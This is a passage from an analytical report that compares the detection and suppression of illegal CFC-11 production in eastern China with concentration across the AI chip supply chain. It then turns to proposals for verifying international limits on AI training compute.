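| Estimate by Montzka and colleagues | 54 | 67 (for 2014–2016) |

Using better models, Montzka and colleagues estimated emissions at 67,000 tonnes a year in 2014–2016, plus or minus 3,000. That was 13,000 tonnes, or about 25 per cent, above the 2002–2012 average. The uncertainty in the increase was large, at plus or minus 5,000 tonnes.

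Weather could have produced part of the slowdown. Winds in the upper atmosphere can change so that less of the air that has lost its CFC-11 returns to ground level, and the concentration there then falls more slowly even with steady emissions. The team ran detailed simulations with real weather data and found that this might account for up to half of the apparent increase in emissions. But simulations with constant emissions could not reproduce the measurements.

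They also had evidence that depended less on the weather. Most CFC-11 is emitted in the northern hemisphere, and air takes time to cross the equator, so the north always has slightly more of the gas. That difference grew by 50 per cent after 2012, and no simulation with constant emissions produced such growth. After 2012, autumn samples from the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii that contained more CFC-11 also contained more of other industrial gases, which had not been the case before. The air in those samples had come from eastern Asia.

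Old foam was an unlikely source of the emissions. The share of the bank escaping each year would have had to double over fifteen years to account for the measurements. Demolition of old buildings should have raised emissions in rich countries first, yet American emissions were falling. Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was making new CFC-11 without reporting it.

### Tracing the source to eastern China

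Measurements from Hawaii were taken too far from Asia to show which country the gas came from. To find out, scientists needed stations close enough to detect plumes of pollution before they dispersed. Two stations, at Gosan on South Korea's Jeju Island and on the Japanese island of Hateruma, recorded spikes of CFC-11 that grew after 2013. Most other stations, mainly in Europe and North America, recorded nothing unusual, according to Dialogue Earth's *How we traced ‘mystery emissions’ of CFCs back to eastern China*, an account by some of the scientists involved.

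The team used weather records to simulate how air had travelled to each station. If a spike arrives whenever the wind has crossed one province but not when it has crossed another, the first is the likelier source. The team compared many readings with the simulations to estimate how much each area had emitted.

CFC-11 emissions from eastern China, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, more than double the earlier level. This rise accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the worldwide increase. *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021), a later review for the treaty's members, put the share at 60 per cent, plus or minus 40 percentage points.

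Nobody has traced the rest. The two stations could detect emissions from only part of China, and according to Dialogue Earth they would have missed the source altogether if it had been a few hundred kilometres further west or south. India, Russia, South America and most of Africa had no suitable stations either. The finding therefore shows that eastern China was a major source, but it doesn't rule out sources in places without instruments.

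### What the foam makers said

Two months after the scientists' first announcement, EIA's *Blowing It* reported that eighteen companies in ten Chinese provinces had told its investigators they used CFC-11 to make polyurethane foam, the rigid insulation in buildings and refrigerators. CFC-11 served as the blowing agent, which manufacturers mix into the liquid ingredients and which expands into bubbles as the foam sets. According to EIA, some companies made the CFC-11 themselves, while others bought it from factories whose locations they would not disclose.

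The companies said they used CFC-11 because it made better foam and cost about 1,000 yuan ($150) a tonne less than the legal alternative, HCFC-141b. Fines ranged from 5,000 to 1 million yuan, according to Cooling Post's *CFC11 in China a “massive crime”*. A workshop that used 50 tonnes would have saved 50,000 yuan, ten times the smallest fine, though inspectors could also confiscate its stock.

The phase-out of HCFCs may have contributed to the rise in CFC-11 emissions. HCFCs were the first replacements for CFCs, but they also damage ozone slightly, and developing countries had to start limiting them in 2013, the year the rise began. China was also in the middle of a building boom, with strong demand for insulation. Some companies rented factories to make foam with CFC-11, and others offered the chemical online, according to Scientific American's *Mystery Solved*.

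Illegal producers could hide because CFC-11 is fairly easy to make. One of EIA's contacts said producers moved frequently to avoid inspectors, and another said his suppliers were in Inner Mongolia. A foam maker kept the legal chemical in stock "just for show". Another foam maker said local officials phoned before inspections to tell him to shut down for the day.

Interviews like these need some caution, because a trader who is breaking the law has an incentive to say that everyone does it, and a supplier who wants a sale may exaggerate how much he can deliver. EIA did send foam samples from some of the companies to a laboratory, which found CFC-11 in them. It also calculated that emissions from the level of use the companies described could explain most of the rise the scientists had measured. But that calculation applies a few companies' answers to a whole industry. The 18 companies were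 more than 85 per cent of those EIA surveyed, which implies a sample of about 20.

The amounts suggest that the trade was substantial. Much of the blowing agent stays in the foam, so production must have exceeded emissions. If a third of the gas escaped during foam-making, 13,000 tonnes of extra emissions a year would require about 39,000 tonnes of new CFC-11 a year. That is nearly as much as the 44,000 tonnes of CFCs that China's legal plants made in 1996.

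### China's crackdown

The Chinese government inspected 1,172 companies and found CFC-11 in samples from ten of them, according to *Crackdown on illegal CFCs* by VASA, an Australian trade body. It recovered about 180 tonnes of raw materials and almost 30 tonnes of CFC-11, which is less than one day's worth of the extra emissions.

From June to August 2019 the environment ministry inspected another 656 businesses in 11 provinces. It reported 16 that were using CFC-11 illegally and demolished one production site, according to EIA's *Major Climate Win*. The ministry found CFC-11 at 1 to 2 per cent of the companies it checked, while EIA had found it at most of the companies in its much smaller sample. Neither figure is a good estimate of how common illegal use was. EIA had probably looked where it expected to find offenders. The ministry arrived after months of publicity and, if the foam maker's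 story about phone calls was typical, sometimes after a warning.

Local officials also closed factories. In Xingfu, a town in Shandong, a refrigerator maker told the New York Times that he had learned only the year before that CFC-11 harmed the atmosphere. Officials ordered him to close while the reporter was there, according to Climate Home News.

The ministry's more promising step was to monitor producers of the raw material, carbon tetrachloride. Making 39,000 tonnes of CFC-11 takes about 44,000 tonnes of it, and only 16 companies in China made it. The ministry sent supervisors to all 16 and installed equipment to track their production and deliveries in real time. The hidden CFC plants could move, but they still depended on a raw material that few companies made. The ministry also announced six laboratories to test foam for banned gases and proposed higher fines.

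Emissions then fell quickly. Chipperfield and colleagues found that they dropped by 18,000 tonnes in 2019, from about 70,000 tonnes in 2018, and returned to the level of 2008–2012. Eastern China accounted for about 60 per cent of the fall. Again the measured change was larger than the inspectors' results could explain, perhaps because many companies stopped before anyone visited them.

Some of the illegal production may have ended before the scientists went public. Plants often make CFC-12 along with CFC-11, and emissions of CFC-12 from eastern China dropped suddenly in about 2016. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride there began to fall in about 2017. Foam makers may have been using up their stocks by then. But worldwide CFC-11 emissions stayed high through 2018, so publicity and inspections probably still mattered, especially for the foam makers.

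### How much escaped

Chipperfield and colleagues estimated that unreported production added between 120,000 and 440,000 tonnes of CFC-11 emissions from 2012 to 2019. American plants made about 92,000 tonnes of the gas in 1986, so the extra emissions equalled roughly one to five years of American production at that rate.

The range is wide because nobody knows what emissions would have been without the illegal plants. The lower figure assumes that emissions would have kept falling slowly, as they did from 2002 to 2012. The upper figure uses the treaty technology panel's inventory of old foam and equipment, which implies that emissions would have fallen much faster after 2010.

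The damage to the ozone layer is small. Chipperfield's team expected the extra gas to delay the layer's return to 1980 levels by 0.4 to 1.3 years worldwide, and by 0.5 to 3.1 years over Antarctica. Those estimates do not fully cover the gas still inside the new foam, which will leak out over the coming decades. That stock could be as large as 112,000 tonnes in eastern China alone, and a worldwide estimate cited by EIA runs from 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes.

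### Why official reports missed it

The treaty's figures come from governments, which can report only what they know. An unlicensed plant in Inner Mongolia did not report its output, so China's official figure stayed near zero, perhaps without anyone in Beijing falsifying it. Local officials who warned factories of inspections kept the central government from learning more.

Trade records were little help because CFC-11 could cross borders inside another product. A seller told EIA he could mix it into polyol, one of the liquid ingredients of foam, and export the mixture without a licence. Another said exporters could label the mixture as containing HCFC-141b. A customs officer would have had to test the liquid to detect the CFC-11.

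The treaty also had no inspectors or monitoring programme of its own. It depended on atmospheric scientists funded by national research agencies. Their measurements worked as a check because they did not need the producers' cooperation. CFC-11 has no natural source, lasts for decades, and mixes throughout the atmosphere, so monitoring stations could detect emissions even when a company had hidden its factory from the police.

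This check has limits too. The first published warning came about five years after the rise began, because scientists had to separate a small signal from the effects of weather. *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy*, a comment on the treaty's record, calls the detection quick, and it was quicker than the official system, which had detected nothing. Air samples also show only gas that has escaped, so if producers had sealed all their CFC-11 into foam that didn't leak, the stations would have recorded no change.

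The same comment mentions the manageable number of sources as one explanation people give for the treaty's success. But cheap CFCs from the large plants had kept small plants from growing. Once the large plants closed, a small producer only had to match the price of the legal substitute.

### What the treaty's members have changed

Within months, the treaty's members adopted decisions reminding governments of their duty to report and asked their scientific and technical panels to investigate, according to UNEP. In 2021 they asked the treaty's secretariat to explore ways to improve atmospheric monitoring, which could eventually close some of the gaps in coverage over India, Russia, Africa and South America.

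They have done less about the reporting system. They have continued to discuss illegal production and trade since 2020, including at a workshop in 2023, but the resulting decisions have mostly concerned sharing information and monitoring the air, according to EIA's *Briefing to the Informal Meeting on Facilitating Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (2025).

The briefing describes the secretariat's review of 100 national licensing systems. Only 70 explicitly required a licence for exports, although the treaty has required one since the 1997 amendment. About a quarter covered goods in transit, the route smugglers of Russian CFCs had used thirty years earlier. Only 29 issued a separate licence for each shipment. A member has to report that it has a licensing system, but nobody independently checks whether it works.

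Trade figures also remain incomplete. Each year since 2019, between 79 and 87 members have failed to report which countries their imports came from, so the secretariat cannot match one country's exports with another's imports, which might reveal a case like Nepal's. EIA wants compulsory advance notice of shipments and a central database linking the licensing systems. As a campaign group, it has an interest in stressing the gaps, but the counts come from the secretariat.

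### Chemicals the treaty still lets companies make

CFC production never fell to zero because the treaty exempts feedstocks, which are chemicals used up in making something else. Its members assumed that this use would release only "insignificant" amounts. EIA's *Chemical Nightmare* (2022) reports that companies made about 188,000 tonnes of CFCs in 2020, 99 per cent of it for feedstock use in the producing country. That is more than half of what the four American makers produced in 1986. Feedstock use of all the ozone-depleting substances the treaty controls came to nearly 1.5 million tonnes in 2020.

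Only four members reported making CFCs in 2020, so the legal industry is again concentrated, at least by country, but its emissions are still hard to establish. Companies used about 131,000 tonnes of CFC-113 as feedstock in 2014. Assuming the 0.5 per cent loss of a well-run plant, emissions should have been about 655 tonnes. Estimates from air measurements for 2014–2016 were about 7,800 tonnes a year, about twelve times as much. The higher figure depends on assumptions about how much old CFC-113 is still leaking, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

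Governments report how much feedstock their countries produce and use, but they don't have to report what each plant makes with it or how much escapes. The manufacturing processes are often trade secrets. Some chemicals form in the middle of a process and never leave the plant as a product, so nobody reports them. These gaps could also let a company buy carbon tetrachloride as a legal feedstock and sell some of it to an illegal CFC maker.

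Carbon tetrachloride is still escaping in eastern China. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* estimates that the region emitted 7,600 tonnes a year, based on about 12,000 air samples from two sites. That is below the 10,000 tonnes a year of 2014–2017 but no lower than in 2011–2012, before the rise in CFC-11.

Making HFCs, the ozone-safe replacements for CFCs, can also release CFCs, because some production methods use CFCs as feedstock or create them as by-products. *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product* (2024) attributes part of the unexplained CFC emissions to this source. If that is right, the companies responsible may be registered manufacturers making a legal product, and a search for hidden factories would miss them.

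Emissions can continue after they are detected, as they have with HFC-23, a by-product of making HCFC-22. HFC-23 does not harm ozone, but it traps about 14,600 times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide. A 2016 amendment to the treaty requires countries to destroy it as far as practicable. In 2019 emissions were about 17,200 tonnes, compared with the 2,200 expected from governments' reports. In the *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel* (2025), the treaty's scientists put the gap at 11,400 to 12,800 tonnes in 2023, almost unchanged from 2022.

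## How concentrated are frontier AI developers and AI chip suppliers?

Frontier AI developers are less concentrated than most of their suppliers. They train their models on specialised chips designed by companies such as Nvidia. A manufacturer in Taiwan makes most of these chips, using machines that only one company in the world can build. China's hidden CFC plants also depended on suppliers, and the government's most promising step against the plants was to monitor the 16 companies that made their raw material.

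### Lithography machines and chip factories

Chip factories print circuit patterns onto silicon discs called wafers. The finest patterns need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, according to International Business Times' *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026). The market for EUV machines therefore has an HHI of 10,000, the same as TEL's in 2010. In the third quarter of 2026, ASML sold 17 EUV machines for €4.1 billion, or about €240 million each, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026).

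The last TEL maker sold into a shrinking market, whereas ASML cannot keep up with demand for its EUV machines. ASML expects demand to exceed its planned supply in 2027 and 2028, and some customers already want to order for 2030. Growing sales drew PPG and Nalco into the TEL business in the 1960s, but growing sales of EUV machines have not yet drawn in a second maker.

The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the AI chips that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon design, so shipments of AI chips give a rough idea of its market share. In the last quarter of 2025 these four designers accounted for about 97 per cent of the computing power that the five largest designers shipped, and China's Huawei accounted for the other 3 per cent. If TSMC made all of the four companies' chips and none of Huawei's, the HHI for manufacturing was about 9,400. That may be slightly low, because Huawei's leading chip of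 2025 contained parts from TSMC.

The estimate covers only AI chips. Samsung also makes advanced chips, and both companies have committed to buying ASML's next generation of EUV machines.

### Memory

An AI chip sits idle if data reaches it too slowly, so designers surround the processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Nvidia buys HBM from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. A market divided among three companies has an HHI of at least 3,333, reached when each holds a third. If one held 60 per cent and the others 20 each, the HHI would be 4,400.

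Chinese makers do little to reduce this concentration yet. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI's inputs, assumes Nvidia will take 52 per cent of the world's HBM in 2026. It estimates Nvidia will get 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from the two Chinese makers, CXMT and XMC. Allowing for the Chinese output that goes to other buyers, these figures imply that China will make about 1 per cent of the world's HBM in 2026. The same calculation gives about 6 per cent for 2028.

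### Chip design

AI chips differ so much in computing power that a simple count is misleading. Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents by dividing the number of 8-bit calculations a chip can do each second by the number for Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* measures shipments in the last quarter of 2025 in this unit.

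| Designer | H100-equivalents shipped | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% | 4,290 |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% | 467 |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% | 25 |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% | 24 |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% | 9 |
| Total | 4,515,000 | 100% | about 4,800 |

The true figure is probably a little lower, because the list omits smaller designers and the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. The shipment figures are also estimates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that the plausible range for a chip is typically about two-thirds to one and a half times the central estimate, and that a chip's rated performance can differ from its performance in use.

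The HHI of 4,800 for AI chip design is higher than the roughly 3,500 for American CFC makers in 1986, but the AI figure is worldwide and the CFC figure is for one country. In the mid-1970s DuPont, the largest CFC maker, had nearly a quarter of world capacity. An HHI cannot exceed 100 times the largest company's percentage share, so the world index for CFCs was then below 2,500, about half the figure for AI chip design.

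Nvidia's customers have alternatives, though. At the end of 2025, Amazon's Trainium2 chips probably accounted for about half of the electric power for Anthropic's computing, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Anthropic also planned to buy large numbers of Google's chips in 2026. But a developer that switches from Nvidia's chips to Google's or Amazon's still depends on TSMC's factories.

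### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. Their combined share rose from 63 per cent in early 2024 to 71 per cent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had about 25 per cent, the equivalent of 5 million H100 chips. All Chinese companies together had just over 5 per cent, excluding smuggled chips and computing power they rent abroad, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

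These figures give a rough HHI of 1,200 to 1,500, below the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market. Google's share contributes 625 and Meta's, at roughly 10 per cent, another 100. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together have about 36 per cent, which would add about 430 if split evenly and about 750 if split as unevenly as possible, with one of them level with Google. The smaller owners add a little more.

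Frontier developers often rent their compute. OpenAI gets most of its supply from Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic gets most of its from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | Plausible range | Share of the five |
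|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1.25–2.19 million | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1.01–2.55 million | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 0.84–1.72 million | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 0.61–1.64 million | 16% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 0.55–0.70 million | 10% |

The HHI among the five is about 2,200, not far above the 2,000 that five equal companies would have. If DeepMind's true figure is at the top of its range, the HHI rises to about 2,450. DeepMind's range is wide because outsiders don't know exactly how Google divides its chips among DeepMind, its advertising systems and its cloud customers.

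OpenAI used about 10 to 15 per cent of all operating AI chips at the end of 2025, and the five developers together probably used less than half, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)*. Measured against all AI compute in use, they contribute only about 300 to 600 points to the index. The case for treating developers as a concentrated group therefore depends on whether companies outside the group could train comparable models. Microsoft and Amazon own large fleets of AI chips and run their own labs, though those labs appear less advanced than Google's or Meta's.

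Shares also change quickly. At the end of 2024, DeepMind had slightly more compute than OpenAI on Epoch AI's central estimates, and Anthropic had about 209,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a sixth of what it had a year later. In 1988 the EPA could allocate CFC quotas based on 1986 output, but two-year-old figures would be a much worse basis for allocating compute.

Several companies work in more than one layer. Google designs chips, owns more compute than anyone else, rents some of it to Anthropic and sells models that compete with Anthropic's. ASML has invested in Mistral, a French developer. The OECD finds that companies in the AI compute supply chain increasingly combine activities across layers and own shares in one another. An HHI for each layer doesn't capture these ties, so it probably makes the industry look less concentrated than it is.

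| Layer | Date | Approximate HHI |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | Third quarter of 2026 | 10,000 |
| Manufacture of AI chips | Last quarter of 2025 | 9,400 |
| AI chip design | Last quarter of 2025 | 4,800 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 2026 | 3,300 or more |
| Frontier developers, by compute used | December 2025 | 2,200 |
| Ownership of AI compute | End of 2025 | 1,200–1,500 |
| *CFC production in the United States* | *1986* | *3,500* |

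### Chinese chips

Huawei is Nvidia's main challenger outside the American supply chain. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million. The Wall Street Journal has reported the same target for Huawei. But the average Nvidia chip has about seven times the computing power on paper, so Huawei's output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei's total is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, and at most 6 per cent at the edges of Epoch AI's ranges.

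Memory limits Huawei's chip output more than anything else. Epoch AI estimates the company's 2026 production by working out where the memory for each type of chip could come from.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Likely source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, cheaper memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
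| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

About a third of the chips, with roughly two-fifths of the computing power, therefore depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Much of it comes from a stockpile that Chinese companies built up before American export controls on HBM took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Epoch AI describes the smuggling figure, which is based on the unusual revenue of two distributors, as highly speculative. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028.

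Chinese factories seem better able to supply the processors. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. It thought 20,000 a month would be enough for millions of Ascend processors. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that SMIC wants to increase its advanced capacity fivefold within two years, to 100,000 wafers a month. That implies a starting point of about 20,000, less than half of SemiAnalysis's figure, so the two evidently count different production lines or start from different dates.

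Huawei also has to share SMIC's wafers and scarce HBM with its Chinese rival Cambricon, which aims to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*.

Even a large Chinese expansion would leave the industry concentrated. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, China multiplies its HBM capacity by 18 between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or 12 to 18 per cent of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. If Huawei's share of all AI chips rose from 3 to 15 per cent and everyone else's shrank in proportion, the HHI for chip design would fall from 4,800 to about 3,900, still higher than the figure for American CFC makers.

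The index would not capture the main change, which is that a second government would have its own supplier. Chinese CFC plants mattered for the same reason long before they made a large share of the world's output.

Huawei compares better on other measures. Some tasks depend less on calculations per second than on how fast data moves in and out of memory. Measured by this memory bandwidth, Huawei's output using only Chinese HBM is 1.4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2 per cent in 2028. Huawei also joins far more chips into one system than Nvidia does, with plans to connect 8,192 in 2026, which could make up for part of the chips' individual weakness. It has not published the figures needed to judge how well such a system performs.

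### Open-weight models and new developers

Concentration among developers is eroding faster, partly because some companies release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. The estimate leaves out any models that the leading companies have built but not released. A model can also match its rivals on standard tests but do worse in practice.

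The five companies in Epoch AI's table may account for the newest capabilities, but someone who wants the capabilities of four months ago can get them without dealing with any of the five. Chinese developers often release their models openly, despite having access to much less computing power.

New companies have also reached the frontier quickly. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and by the end of 2025 it had more than half as much compute as Anthropic. It could buy chips from Nvidia, so it did not need to design them or build a chip factory. Its new owner, SpaceX, now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

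The growing cost of compute, however, makes the field more concentrated. OpenAI's compute supply grew about 17-fold in two years, and it has committed to spending roughly $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Few newcomers can raise that much. The leading developers' compute has also been growing faster than the world's total, so their share is rising.

### Why a model is easier to copy than a chip factory

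Epoch AI expects China to need until after 2030 to produce its own advanced lithography machines. China's high-bandwidth memory is two generations behind, and Huawei's chips trail Nvidia's by three to four years. By contrast, a new AI model has competitors within months. The main reason for the difference is that a model is a file, which a company can copy at almost no cost once it exists, while a chip factory has to get thousands of physical steps right every time it makes a chip.

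Manufacturing errors show how hard this is. If defects fall at random on a wafer, the share of chips without any is

*share of good chips = e^(−D × A)*

where *D* is the number of defects per square millimetre and *A* is the chip's area. A factory that gets 70 per cent good chips when each one measures 137 square millimetres, the size of a Huawei phone processor, would get only about 12 per cent at 800 square millimetres, which is close to the largest processor that AI companies use.

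This probably explains why Huawei replaced the two 665-square-millimetre processors in its 2025 chip with two of about 400 square millimetres. At the same illustrative defect rate, the share of good processors would rise from 18 to 35 per cent. But smaller processors have less room for circuits, and Chinese factories already fit only about half as many transistors into each square millimetre as TSMC does. Without EUV machines, SMIC has to print fine patterns in several passes, which takes longer and gives more chances for error.

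Huawei hopes to get round the problem by stacking one layer of processor on top of another. Stacking makes defects worse, because both layers have to work. In the same example, about half of the stacks of small phone processors would be good, compared with about 1 per cent of the stacks of large processors. Huawei therefore plans to practise on several generations of phone chips before using the method in an AI chip in 2030. Spending more money cannot speed this up much, since a factory lowers its defect rate mainly by making chips and finding out what went wrong. CFCs were much easier to make, and a workshop could produce them well enough to fill foam.

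Software also slows newcomers to chip design. Engineers have spent years improving Nvidia's programming tools with help from the developers who use them. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, tried to train a model on Huawei's chips with Huawei engineers on site, but could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia's chips. More Chinese developers now use Huawei's chips and can report what fails, so the software gap may close faster than the manufacturing gap.

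A developer who wants to copy last year's model is in a much better position. Meta used 16,000 H100s to train Llama 3, an open-weight model from 2024 that took about twice as much computation to train as OpenAI's GPT-4. Chinese companies owned the equivalent of about a million H100s at the end of 2025, so a training run of that size would have used less than 2 per cent of that capacity.

Matching the newest models takes far more computing power. OpenAI added about 1.4 million H100-equivalents during 2025, more than the recorded holdings of all Chinese companies combined.

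## Could limits on AI be checked through chip suppliers and large developers?

To train an AI model, a developer needs data, algorithms and compute, the amount of calculation that goes into the model. People can copy data and algorithms and send them abroad in minutes. Compute requires chips, which are physical objects that only a few companies make, so governments may find them easier to control.

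In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) gave four reasons why computing power is a good target for regulation, and many later proposals build on their case. Computing power is detectable, because a large training run needs thousands of chips in buildings that use a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because a seller can refuse to supply a chip. It is quantifiable, because officials can measure how much a company has. And a few companies, such as ASML and TSMC, dominate key steps in making the chips.

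CFCs had much the same properties. Officials could weigh them, refuse a company permission to make them and collect records from four American makers. But CFCs did their damage by escaping, so the EPA seldom had to ask what a buyer was doing with them. Whether an AI chip does harm depends on the program it runs, and the same chip can train a dangerous model or help forecast the weather. A regulator therefore has to know what the chips are calculating as well as how many there are. The Montreal Protocol faced a similar problem with feedstock chemicals, whose legality depends on their use, and its accounting is weakest there.

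Sastry and colleagues also listed drawbacks of controlling AI through chips. As algorithms and chips improve, developers can build the same model with less hardware. Some dangerous systems, such as specialised military ones, may need little compute. Controls give countries a reason to smuggle chips or build their own supply chains. Monitoring could expose private data and trade secrets and concentrate power in the hands of whoever runs it. They advised governments to exempt small-scale computing from controls.

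### Three plans for checking a limit

The most detailed plan is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that stops work towards AI far more capable than people at every mental task, which they think could cause human extinction.

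Their draft measures a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that chips perform. It bans any run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and developers may use only training methods on an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips must be in a declared building that inspectors can visit.

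The authors chose 16 chips partly because of how long such a cluster would take to break the rules. An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. If 16 of them run at half that speed, they reach the lower limit in

*10²² ÷ (16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5) ≈ 630,000 seconds*

or about 7.3 days. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP would take a hundred times as long, which is two years. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would have to register anything.

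The ban would be stricter than a freeze because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone can download many of these models, so the draft does not try to recall them, but it limits further training of older models to 10²³ FLOP.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that combines production quotas for chip makers, export licences, a worldwide chip register, identity checks on cloud customers and limits built into the chips themselves. The plan needs all these layers because each has known gaps. One co-author belongs to the campaign group PauseAI.

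In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues asked which AI agreements would allow countries to check one another's compliance. They deliberately made the task hard by assuming, for example, that developers could spread training across many small data centres with little loss, and that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work.

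They concluded that countries could not verify rules about calculations in data centres today, but probably could after five years of serious effort. One scheme would put checking hardware into data centres. It would also need a separate data centre, inspected and trusted by both sides, where computers could test one country's records without showing them to the other. But they expected checks on AI weapons to remain limited even after five years.

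| | Limit on training | Main way of checking | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, approval above 10²² | Inspectors at declared sites | 120 days to register existing chips |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | About 10²⁵ FLOP | Chip register, licences and limits inside chips | Under a year for software limits, several years for tamper-proof ones |
| Harack and colleagues | None of their own | Checking hardware and a jointly trusted data centre | A few years of serious effort |

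### Counting the chips already sold

The EPA began its CFC quotas by counting past output. The MIRI draft would similarly start with an inventory of chips. Countries would have 120 days to list every cluster above the limit, including its location and the type, number and serial numbers of its chips. They would update the list every 90 days, about as often as American CFC makers reported. But CFC makers received quotas they could sell in return for reporting, whereas a company that declared its AI chips would face inspections and receive nothing it could sell.

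Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, used Epoch AI's data to estimate how many of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips could be accounted for. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip does not show where it is, and Epoch AI had identified the sites of only about 15 per cent of the chips, although it had not looked for small sites.

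A ban on chip production would not affect chips already sold, just as bans on CFC production did not affect the "bank" of CFCs already in refrigerators and other equipment. But unlike that gas, which can escape only once, a chip can be used for many training runs. By Epoch AI's estimates, Nvidia will produce more computing power in 2026 than all the world's AI chips had at the end of 2025, so a production ban at the start of 2027 would leave about twice as much computing power available as a ban a year earlier.

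Chips are easier to deal with than old foam or refrigerators in other ways. They typically last only a few years, many are in very large buildings, and an operator can switch them off. Scher and colleagues would count a broken chip as working until officials had certified its destruction, so an owner could not falsely report chips as broken and keep using them.

Failing to detect a few hidden chips could matter much more than failing to detect a few tonnes of CFCs. The damage from CFCs rose roughly in line with tonnage, so a country that hid 1 per cent of world output could do only about 1 per cent of the harm. Scher and colleagues argue that for AI the absolute number of hidden chips matters, whatever their share of the total. A government with 10,000 secret chips can train the same model whether the rest of the world has declared one million chips or a hundred million.

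### Allowances for chips and for calculations

A quota on chip production would be the closest equivalent to a CFC allowance. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that the main chip-producing countries agree on limits, divide them into quotas and license their manufacturers. They borrow the idea from the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which sets yearly production quotas for controlled drugs, and from the oil exporters' group OPEC. The MIRI draft would also let its governing council limit yearly output to enough chips to replace old ones and allow modest growth. Because there are so few makers, officials could easily hand out quotas, but the makers would probably earn windfall profits from the scarcity, as the EPA expected with CFCs.

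Inspectors could check chip output against the supply of components, much as the EPA planned to check CFC output against the supply of carbon tetrachloride, an ingredient. Suppose each chip needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory and a packaging plant has received 8 million. The plant cannot have finished more than 1 million chips. If it reports 800,000, it has to account for the other 1.6 million stacks. Scher and colleagues recommend monitoring memory factories and processor factories for this reason. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier chips, whereas secret CFC-11 factories were always possible.

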